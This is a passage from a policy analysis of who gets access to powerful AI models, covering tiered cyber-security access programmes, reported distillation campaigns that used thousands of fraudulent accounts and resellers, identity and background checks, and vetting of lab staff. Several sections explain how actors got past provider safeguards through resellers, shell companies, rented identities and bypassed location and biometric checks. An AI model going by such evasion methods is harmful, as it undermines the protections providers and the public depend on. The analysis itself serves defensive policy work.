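In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a much smaller group of selected organisations its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software. About 50 partners had access at first, as Davison reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). The company later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026). Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it kept the group small to give defenders time to fix flaws before models of similar strength became public or reached attackers.

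In August Anthropic began to offer Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Customers of Claude Security, its scanning service, can have the model examine their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Partners are building similar products, in which the user might get a patch or an alert but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly. This design makes it less important to know each user's intentions, but someone still has to confirm that users own the code they submit, because a list of flaws in another company's software would help an attacker.

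Direct access widened in October, when Anthropic extended its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations and covers work such as malware analysis and checking reported flaws. Red Team Access covers authorised break-ins and exploit development, and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 people in each. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. It allows 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so an individual researcher can now apply for successors to the model that only about 50 partners had in April.

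Anthropic publishes more detail than OpenAI about the evidence it wants from applicants. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can submit a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must provide proof of a security programme, such as an annual report or a security certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants who meet all the requirements may still be rejected.

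For Red Team Access, Anthropic relies partly on applicants' own statements. Organisations attest that they use company-controlled devices and run background checks on their staff, and in-house teams confirm that they have permission for their tests. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, but it does not ask for the system owner's consent before each test. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's list of required details mentions a beneficial owner, although OpenAI's allows for unspecified "trust information". A shell company like the one MiniMax reportedly used could supply every company detail on Anthropic's list.

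Monitoring partly makes up for this. By default, Anthropic requires customers in the programme to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. On Amazon Bedrock, where staff can't yet review what the automatic filters flag, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can join.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. In September, an email from Anthropic (2026) to a customer described a form for approved users whose legitimate work the filters still block. OpenAI's support staff can also look into blocked requests, but the company does not override failed verifications, including for Daybreak.

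Graded access has spread unevenly to other companies and fields. Google's Fairwind programme offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to Shao. Anthropic keeps its biology filters on in every tier of its verification programme, even though it has argued that safe access to biology help requires information about users and their employers. The rules for security work would also be hard to apply to biology, because a network's owner can authorise a test but a virus has no owner to give permission. A provider would have to rely on the laboratory's own approvals, such as those from its biosafety committee.

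### Three difficult applicants

An unaffiliated researcher looks for flaws in popular software and reports them to the makers. Anthropic expressly admits such people to Defense Access and counts their independent research as internal use. If a software maker doubts a report, the researcher may want to write an exploit to prove it. Defense Access covers "validation" of a flaw, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. The researcher could register a company, but the small-firm route requires two certified testers and a year's wait. A CVE credit in the company's name might let it avoid both requirements. At OpenAI, the researcher can apply for Blue but not Red. Both companies treat membership of an organisation as evidence of legitimacy, although the insider cases show that it doesn't guarantee good conduct.

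A small foreign hospital, such as one that employs the Dutch engineer from the earlier example, has an obvious reason to want help. Neither company lists US nationality among its requirements, so the hospital could qualify for access, whereas a citizenship rule would exclude it. However, OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and a hospital outside the supported regions cannot get access, whatever evidence it provides.

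The hospital may find the technical conditions harder to meet than the identity check. Anthropic requires multi-factor sign-in and weekly replacement of API keys for Defense Access. From 15 December 2026, it will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and stop accepting long-lived keys. A hospital with two IT staff might do better with a finished product built on Mythos, or with an outside testing firm that has its own approval. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company has offered defenders $1 billion in credits, which would help with costs but wouldn't provide more IT staff.

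A contractor with several clients is harder to classify, because the contractor uses the model on systems that other people own. OpenAI's rules permit work on other people's systems with explicit permission, but they also limit Daybreak to "approved internal use" and bar its use in customer-facing work. It is unclear which rule governs a contractor who tests a client's network and hands over a written report.

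Anthropic is more explicit, requiring a second approval for client work, usually as a managed service, and a separate approval for each service. The contractor's staff may use Claude, but clients may not prompt it or see its raw output, and may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. An officer of the contractor's company must sign off on the arrangement. These rules make the contractor answerable for all its clients' jobs, but they do not let Anthropic confirm that a particular client owns a particular network, so a contractor who misuses one job among twenty would be hard to spot.

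### Who sets the tiers

Graded access lets a private company decide who counts as a legitimate defender. One objection is that the companies use criteria that outsiders cannot inspect and that favour large institutions. RUSI raised part of this objection in its questions about graded access. It has some force, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it judges an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider ecosystem, and a large security vendor can make that case more easily than a lone researcher. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners without an open application like the one it now runs for verification. In June it admitted a small number of Indian organisations without naming them, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*.

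OpenAI had already addressed this worry in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid arbitrary decisions by using "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as KYC and identity verification, and automating them over time. It considered it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wanted the tools to reach legitimate users large and small. Two days later, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) added that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

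The reply is fairly convincing for Blue, which accepts individuals and relies heavily on an identity check and a hardware key. It is less convincing for Red and GPT-6 Cyber, where OpenAI has moved towards case-by-case approval and excluded individual applicants. OpenAI has a security reason for this, since the model in Red answers almost everything and an organisation has more to lose from misuse than an anonymous user does. But that is a reason to examine individuals more closely, and it doesn't explain why none can apply.

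There is also a case for keeping the criteria secret, because an attacker who knows them exactly can prepare the right documents. Anthropic's published list suggests that a company can disclose much of what it looks for and still keep its discretion. The items on that list also take time or money to fake. Requiring a year-old company with two certified testers would deter an ordinary criminal, but an intelligence service could afford both. The requirement would also be a real obstacle for a two-person firm that opened last month.

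Outsiders could test for favouritism if the companies published how many applicants of each size and country they approve and reject. The available figures are of little help. Anthropic's total of about 200 Glasswing organisations includes only those it admitted, and the thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams OpenAI mentioned in April were a goal.

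## Organised evasion through false accounts and resellers

A company that a provider has refused can regain access by using other people's names, and a rich company can do this thousands of times. The best-documented examples are distillation campaigns by rival developers. Most of the accused developers are Chinese, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so these cases test a country-based restriction as well as checks on individual accounts.

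### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

None of the three labs could buy access openly, so they used resellers, who spread accounts across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

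The country restriction forced the labs to use intermediaries and put up with losing accounts, but it did not stop MiniMax from collecting millions of answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might do, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. It also matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not mention passports or selfies as evidence in any of the three cases.

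Outsiders cannot inspect that metadata, but other companies besides Anthropic have reported such activity. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. Google has documented similar attempts against its Gemini models.

Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. By April it was also checking some users' identity documents. Larger campaigns followed. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic sent a letter to the US Senate's banking committee on 10 June accusing operators linked to Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts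 to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Reuters saw the letter.

ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added together, and better detection may account for some of the increase. Stricter checks at a few entry points still left enough others open for a much bigger campaign. The figures do not show how well a check on everyone would work, because Anthropic was checking only some users.

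Individual accounts were also used more heavily. The February totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account over the whole period, whereas at Alibaba's peak each account averaged about 850 in a single day.

ThePrint reports that Anthropic alleged Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers through Claude and used its responses as training data. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information. This practice would also be hard to catch with an identity check, because the questions come from real customers with ordinary requests, who may not know that Claude is involved. Checking their passports would reveal nothing about the company collecting the answers.

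### A market with ordinary customers

The resellers do not depend on AI labs for their business. Lawfare, a national-security publication, reports that a supply chain has grown up to sell American models to people in mainland China, citing Zilan Qian's profile of the market for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The supply chain gets customers past location blocks, phone verification, credit card requirements and live biometric identity checks. Lawfare considers the distillation campaigns an offshoot of this market, which it expects to be hard to dismantle.

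Most of these buyers probably just want a better model, but their requests hide the distillers' traffic and their payments help keep the resellers in business. Closing a whole country therefore pushes harmless customers towards the same resellers that the labs use. Opening China to ordinary customers would shrink the resellers' market and let the provider see more of its users directly. It would also make access easier for the labs and for users such as the one who had Claude draft military briefings, so the effect on harmless customers does not by itself settle whether the restriction is worthwhile.

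### What the US agencies alleged

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

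SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies' advisory contains no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the distillation. The agencies infer that Beijing knew about it, which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered it.

Much of the advisory lists the models each company used and the skills it wanted to copy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies also describe suspicious patterns, including groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. These details make the accusation more specific than earlier ones, but readers still have to trust the agencies about who was behind the accounts.

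The agencies state that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used the newer models to train later versions of its own models, but then the advisory has the period wrong. Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to download, so customer checks could not have kept Moonshot from using it.

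China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The ministry said that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique. The agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to false accounts, evasion of regional restrictions and breaches of the providers' terms. In defending the technique, the ministry did not address these objections.

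### What the agencies recommended

The agencies asked US AI companies to take three immediate steps. Companies should look for abnormal prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. They should also share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because each sees only part of a campaign. None of these steps is an identity check, but SecureWorld reports that the advisory's further mitigations include access controls and limits on request rates. eSecurity Planet's own recommendations include stronger account verification.

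When a campaign uses many accounts on several services, a provider that examines each applicant separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. Comparing thousands of accounts can expose the organisation behind them, so it makes sense for labs to share information about them. SecureWorld notes, however, that competing labs have no established system for doing this at the scale proposed, and that the agencies did not specify who should organise one or what legal protection participants would have.

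Altering answers can harm honest customers. The agencies advise companies not to tell suspected distillers that they are getting worse answers, since a warning would help them evade the measure, but to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators. A business that processes millions of documents can look like a distiller, and eSecurity Planet cautions that high volume alone does not prove malicious use. If the provider mistakes such a business for a distiller, the business may pay for degraded answers without learning that it has anything to appeal against, whereas someone who fails an identity check knows that something went wrong. Customer checks could reduce these mistakes, because a provider that already knows why a hospital group sends so many requests has a reason not to suspect it.

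### Evidence from company formation and banking

Financial regulators have tried for decades to stop people from hiding behind companies. International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to identify the real owners. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms complied in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in about 180 countries. They randomly varied whether the customer appeared low-risk or showed signs of corruption or links to terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or offered extra money to avoid them.

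In 48% of their replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity document. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding providers of the rules did not improve compliance, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering them a premium made them much less likely to demand certified documents.

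These percentages cover only the providers that replied, and providers that didn't reply may sometimes have been refusing. Some providers might also have asked for documents later. The experiment is also old, and governments have since changed their rules. A 2021 US law required many companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country.

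The experiment matters for AI access because a provider that accepts a company's registration papers relies on whoever registered the company, and a lab can hide behind a shell company, as MiniMax reportedly did. The effect of offering a premium also matters because a well-funded lab can pay an intermediary more than an ordinary customer would.

The authorities stop only a small share of criminal money, according to three estimates. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that the authorities seized less than 1% of such money, probably around 0.2%. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimates that anti-money-laundering policy has an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than 100 times the amount recovered. Europol's *Does crime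 still pay?* (2016) found that authorities in the European Union ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of estimated criminal proceeds.

Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argue in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that the data are too weak for a sound evaluation of anti-money-laundering rules. Nobody can count criminal money directly, so the percentage seized depends on an estimated total that may be wrong. That percentage also leaves out crimes that the rules deter and investigations that bank records make possible. These objections weaken any precise claim that the checks fail, but they do not show that the checks intercept much money.

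Providers of hosted AI models have one advantage over banks. They can judge an account by all its activity, even when the name on it is false, whereas a bank may see only one transfer in a chain that passes through several countries.

### What a million exchanges might cost

To estimate how much a check could add to a distiller's costs, suppose the distiller wants *N* exchanges, each account costs *a* dollars, and the provider charges *u* dollars per exchange and bans each account after *r* exchanges. The total cost is *N* × (*a*/*r* + *u*).

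The inputs below are illustrative and not drawn from market prices. An unverified account costs $5, and a verified one costs $50 because the distiller has to pay someone to pass the check. Each exchange costs two cents in usage fees. The provider bans an account after either 100 exchanges or 1,000, which is close to the averages in Anthropic's February and June figures.

| Account | Exchanges before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Usage fees | Total for a million exchanges |
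|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 1,000 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Verified | 1,000 | 1,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Unverified | 100 | 10,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Verified | 100 | 10,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $520,000 |

On these numbers, making accounts ten times as expensive nearly triples the distiller's total cost, and so does banning them ten times as fast. Doing both multiplies it by about 21, because the distiller has to buy many more accounts at the higher price.

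For a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges, the size that Anthropic first attributed to Alibaba, the total cost would rise from $720,000 to about $2 million with verification alone, and to about $15 million with verification and faster bans. DeepSeek said publicly that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but the NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. A company prepared to spend millions on training might well accept a $2 million bill, but it would have more reason to hesitate at $15 million.

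Besides money, the distiller would need enough identities. The campaign with faster bans would need 288,000 accounts, and if the provider allowed each person to verify only one, the distiller would have to find that many people or false identities. A forger would need about seven attempts on average for each success against a document checker that accepts 13.8% of fraudulent documents, as one did in the Department of Homeland Security's tests.

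The calculation may overstate the cost to the distiller. Resellers can recover much of the price of an account from their ordinary customers, whose requests may also delay a ban by making the account look normal. Flat-rate subscriptions could lower usage fees, and the agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. The results also depend heavily on the assumed price of a verified account. If people would lend their identities for $10, verification alone would add only $5,000 per million exchanges.

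### Making the answers less useful

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. These methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. Distillers want this reasoning because models trained on it perform better, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, compared with 71.8% for one trained only on summaries of that reasoning.

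Anthropic restricted how new API accounts could handle the reasoning of its latest models and added automatic filters that block attempts to extract it. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, the company has also charged for requests that its most accurate filters block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began.

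The reduction is large, but narrower than the headline figure suggests. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the company as referring to the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted. Distillers can still collect Claude's ordinary answers, and the test scores suggest that even summaries of its reasoning have considerable value. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't detect.

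Some honest developers have had to update their software, and customers still have to pay for requests that the filters block by mistake. Anthropic says the filters' false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The most accurate identity system in the General Services Administration's trial had a far higher error rate, rejecting 10.5% of genuine users, but the filters check every request, and a heavy user may send thousands. If the filters' rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block.

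Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. As 许 reports, the company acknowledges that distillers are paying customers, which gives providers a reason to do nothing. It also warns that distillers will move to less protected models unless other companies adopt similar defences. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had been more optimistic in an April memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he thought the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improved.

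### What identity checks add

Against organisations like these, an identity check mainly makes each account more expensive. The total cost rises most when the provider also bans accounts quickly. The check also helps the provider link accounts if a reseller uses the same person's document twice. A reseller can avoid this by using a different stranger's document for each account, but shared payment details or synchronised requests may still show that the accounts are connected.

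A verified name helps less with attribution when the person named has lent out their passport for a small fee and knows nothing about the lab using the account. Anthropic identified DeepSeek and Moonshot from traces that the companies' own researchers and senior staff left in their requests.

Finding the beneficial owner of a business account comes closer to identifying who receives the model's answers, but the shell-company experiment shows how easily a determined buyer might hide that owner. A nationality rule would have the same weakness, since a reseller could pay people with the right passports to open the accounts.

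## Background checks on individuals

People who rent out their passports to a reseller can pass an identity check, but a background check might reveal their debts, an earlier fraud or their ties to the buyer. Background checks take much longer than selfie checks, so they suit small groups with dangerous access, such as a lab's own staff, better than the general public.

### What investigators examine

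The lightest check compares a name with government lists of people under sanctions, suspected terrorists and buyers barred from receiving US technology. It finds only people a government has already identified, and it can flag an innocent person who has the same name as someone listed. An ordinary employment check also covers past jobs, qualifications and criminal convictions.

A US security clearance, which lets its holder see classified information, requires a much deeper inquiry. Applicants complete a long questionnaire about their lives. Investigators compare the answers with official and financial records and interview the applicant, and often former colleagues and neighbours. Officials then decide under criteria known as SEAD-4. The Security Executive Agent, the official in charge of federal vetting policy, brought these criteria into force in June 2017.

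SEAD-4 contains 13 guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems. Each guideline lists facts that may disqualify an applicant and facts that may ease the concern. Heavy debt is a concern because it may tempt a person to sell secrets, and unexplained wealth is a concern because it may come from secrets already sold. An official can discount debts that followed a divorce or a lost job if the applicant dealt with them responsibly.

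Relatives abroad count against an applicant only if they create a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation. The official considers which country the relatives live in, how close their contact with the applicant is, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. A second citizenship does not by itself disqualify an applicant, but concealing a foreign passport may.

Officials must weigh the good in an applicant's life against the bad, considering how old the applicant was at the time of any misconduct and whether it is likely to happen again. A single serious fact can still be enough for a refusal. Lying on the questionnaire counts heavily because the inquiry depends on what applicants disclose. Officials must also resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which means turning away some trustworthy people to avoid approving a dangerous one.

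The depth of a background check depends on how much damage a person could do in the position. Under SEAD-4, a position can be sensitive even if the person in it never sees a classified document. By the same reasoning, a technician who can copy a lab's model weights needs a deeper check than a senior manager who cannot.

Someone who was reliable when hired may later run into debt or come under pressure. Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared staff every few years, but they now rely more on continuous vetting, in which software regularly searches criminal, financial and other records and alerts officials to changes. Federal directives listed by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center also cover what staff must report about themselves and investigators' use of public social media.

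### Why rare threats produce false alarms

Even an accurate check flags mostly harmless people when very few of the people it checks are dangerous. Suppose a check catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table applies these rates to the users of a popular model and to the staff of a lab. The numbers of malicious people are assumptions because nobody knows the real numbers.

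| | Users of a hosted model | Employees of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 100,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious people among them | 1,000 | 2 |
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Malicious people caught | 900 | 1.8 on average |
| Malicious people missed | 100 | 0.2 on average |
| Harmless people flagged | 999,990 | About 20 |
| Malicious share of those flagged | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 12 |

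If *p* is the share of people who are malicious, *c* the share of malicious people flagged and *f* the share of harmless people flagged, the malicious share of those flagged is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For the model's users, this share is 0.00001 × 0.9 / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.01), or about 0.09%.

The check gives useful information in both cases. A flagged user is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as a user picked at random, but there are still more than 1,100 flagged users to investigate for each wrongdoer. If each investigation took one day, the million flagged users would occupy more than 4,000 investigators for a year, while one investigator could deal with the lab's 22 flagged employees in about a month.

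A provider that closed accounts based on the flag alone would shut out about a million harmless people. It would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about nine in a million for half of the flagged users to be malicious. A second check on flagged users would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, it would leave about 10,000 harmless people and 810 malicious ones flagged, but the two checks together would miss 190 of the original 1,000 malicious users. However, two checks that draw on the same records are likely to make the same mistakes.

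Checking a smaller group works better if malicious users make up a larger share of it. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a model that will write exploits, and 100 of them are malicious. The same check would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so nearly half of those flagged would be malicious. This is a good argument for vetting applicants to the highest tiers of trusted access and leaving ordinary users alone. Such vetting does nothing about the other 900 malicious users, who never apply and can use only the public model.

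### Lie detectors

Nobody has published reliable figures for how many spies background investigations catch or how many loyal people they reject. The closest thing to a measured test is the polygraph, which records changes in heart rate and other bodily functions while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed its use on government employees.

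The council's committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the research gave reason to expect. An index of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten. It does not mean that the test catches 90% of spies, because that share depends on how suspicious a result the examiner counts as a failure.

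A cut-off that catches 8 of the 10 spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees, while one that fails only 39 loyal employees catches just 2 spies. The base rate is one in 1,000, the same as for the lab in the table above. With the more sensitive cut-off, a lab of 2,000 would wrongly flag about 320 people, rather than the 20 in the table, and would catch slightly fewer of its malicious employees.

Results in practice would probably be worse, because all 57 studies the committee used tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Someone who has just taken part in a mock theft knows what a question about it refers to, but an honest employee asked a general question about past disclosures may be unsure of the truthful answer. The National Research Council called the evidence as a whole scanty and scientifically weak. It also warned that spies might learn to control their reactions,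 and that honest people from stigmatised groups might react in ways that look deceptive.

The committee did think polygraphs might deter some spies and prompt others to confess, if people believed the tests worked. It advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. SEAD-4 similarly forbids officials to penalise someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts. Congress told the Energy Department to revamp its polygraph programme in light of the committee's report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

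AI labs could not simply copy the government's use of lie detectors, because US law bars most private employers from using them on staff but exempts government agencies. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that, before the ban, 400,000 workers a year suffered consequences after wrongly failing the tests.

### Cleared insiders who spied

Some of the most damaging American spies held high clearances for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. A colleague reported his unexplained wealth in 1989, but investigators did not arrest him until 1994, after matching his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague's suspicions led to an interview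 in 1996, but she was not arrested until 2001. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years, until the bureau paid a former Russian intelligence officer for a file that exposed him.

In each case, the key evidence dated from after the person was hired. Ames's bank records suggest that financial checks can work if someone follows up on them. The Hanssen case is less encouraging because the evidence came from a foreign intelligence service's files, which few employers can buy.

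Continuous vetting should shorten the delay between a warning sign and an inquiry, but its record against spies and leakers is hard to judge. The Defense Department had enrolled its cleared staff in continuous vetting by late 2021, yet Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and ordered him to stop, but he kept his access. Logs of his computer use could have shown what he was reading at work, which court and credit records would not, but the logs would have helped only if someone had acted on them.

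A recent case at OpenAI also involved conduct inside the office. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a charge against an engineer whom the company hired in July 2025. On 30 September, staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone put it there. Security cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several earlier dates, although the engineer was not authorized to attend meetings there.

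The engineer's background gave little reason for suspicion. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, report that the engineer had studied at MIT, worked at Meta, obtained a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it had used its own models to work out where the device came from and had no sign of the engineer taking weights, source code or customer data. The charge is unproven, but if it is true, searching the building was more useful than the hiring check.

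These cases of cleared spies cannot show how well vetting predicts betrayal, because they include only its failures. Anyone vetting stopped from spying would be among the rejected applicants, but agencies do not follow those people to learn what they would have done with access, and most never get the chance to betray anything. To measure the error rates, an agency would have to give real secrets to a random sample of people it distrusted. A low rate of betrayal among cleared staff might mean that vetting works well, or that very few applicants were inclined to spy.

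Undetected spies make the figures even less certain. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, told senators in April that prosecutors bring only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, against thousands of incidents. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) also writes that companies stay silent because they fear retaliation from China, a fall in their share price and questions about their management. The figure of thousands can only be a guess, but the reasons for silence are plausible, and they make public cases a poor sample of all thefts.

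### Vetting staff at AI labs

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security in July 2026, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel propose that AI labs keep hiring foreign researchers and control what each employee can access. They base this on the technology control plan, a set of written procedures that defence contractors, chip makers and universities use to decide who may handle export-controlled technology. According to BIS guidance, such a plan should cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

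Most companies log who opens which stored file, but an employee with access to an unreleased AI model can ask it to produce sensitive information that no file contains. Khawam and Schnabel therefore propose that labs log what staff ask the model and what it answers. These logs would deter misuse and give investigators a record of any that occurs.

The vetting itself would have roughly three levels.

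| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration or citizenship status, and government lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber abilities | A review of travel, contacts and financial ties involving certain countries |
| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, SEAD-4 factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and continuous vetting |

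The questions at the middle level come from an existing arms-export rule on foreign contacts. Under the plan, some foreign employees would still need export licences for controlled work.

The base-rate calculation supports this design. If 50 of a lab's 2,000 employees could move the weights, deep checks with a 1% false-positive rate would have about a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them. With so few false alarms, the lab could investigate each one thoroughly and listen to the employee's explanation. But the design relies on technical controls to keep the other 1,950 employees away from the weights, because a light check would miss most spies among them.

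The OpenAI case also points to a weakness in grading jobs only by access to models and weights. This approach gives too little attention to people who can enter the building, who could capture research plans with a recorder in a conference room without touching a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such a barrier also reduces the number of people who need deep vetting.

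### California's disclosure law and the federal offer

Most leading US labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act gives job applicants rights over certain background reports. As Khawam and Schnabel explain, an employer that commissions such a report from an outside firm must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. Lyons objected in his testimony that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. If the report explains why investigators suspect a link to a foreign intelligence service, a copy would help a real spy learn what had given them away.

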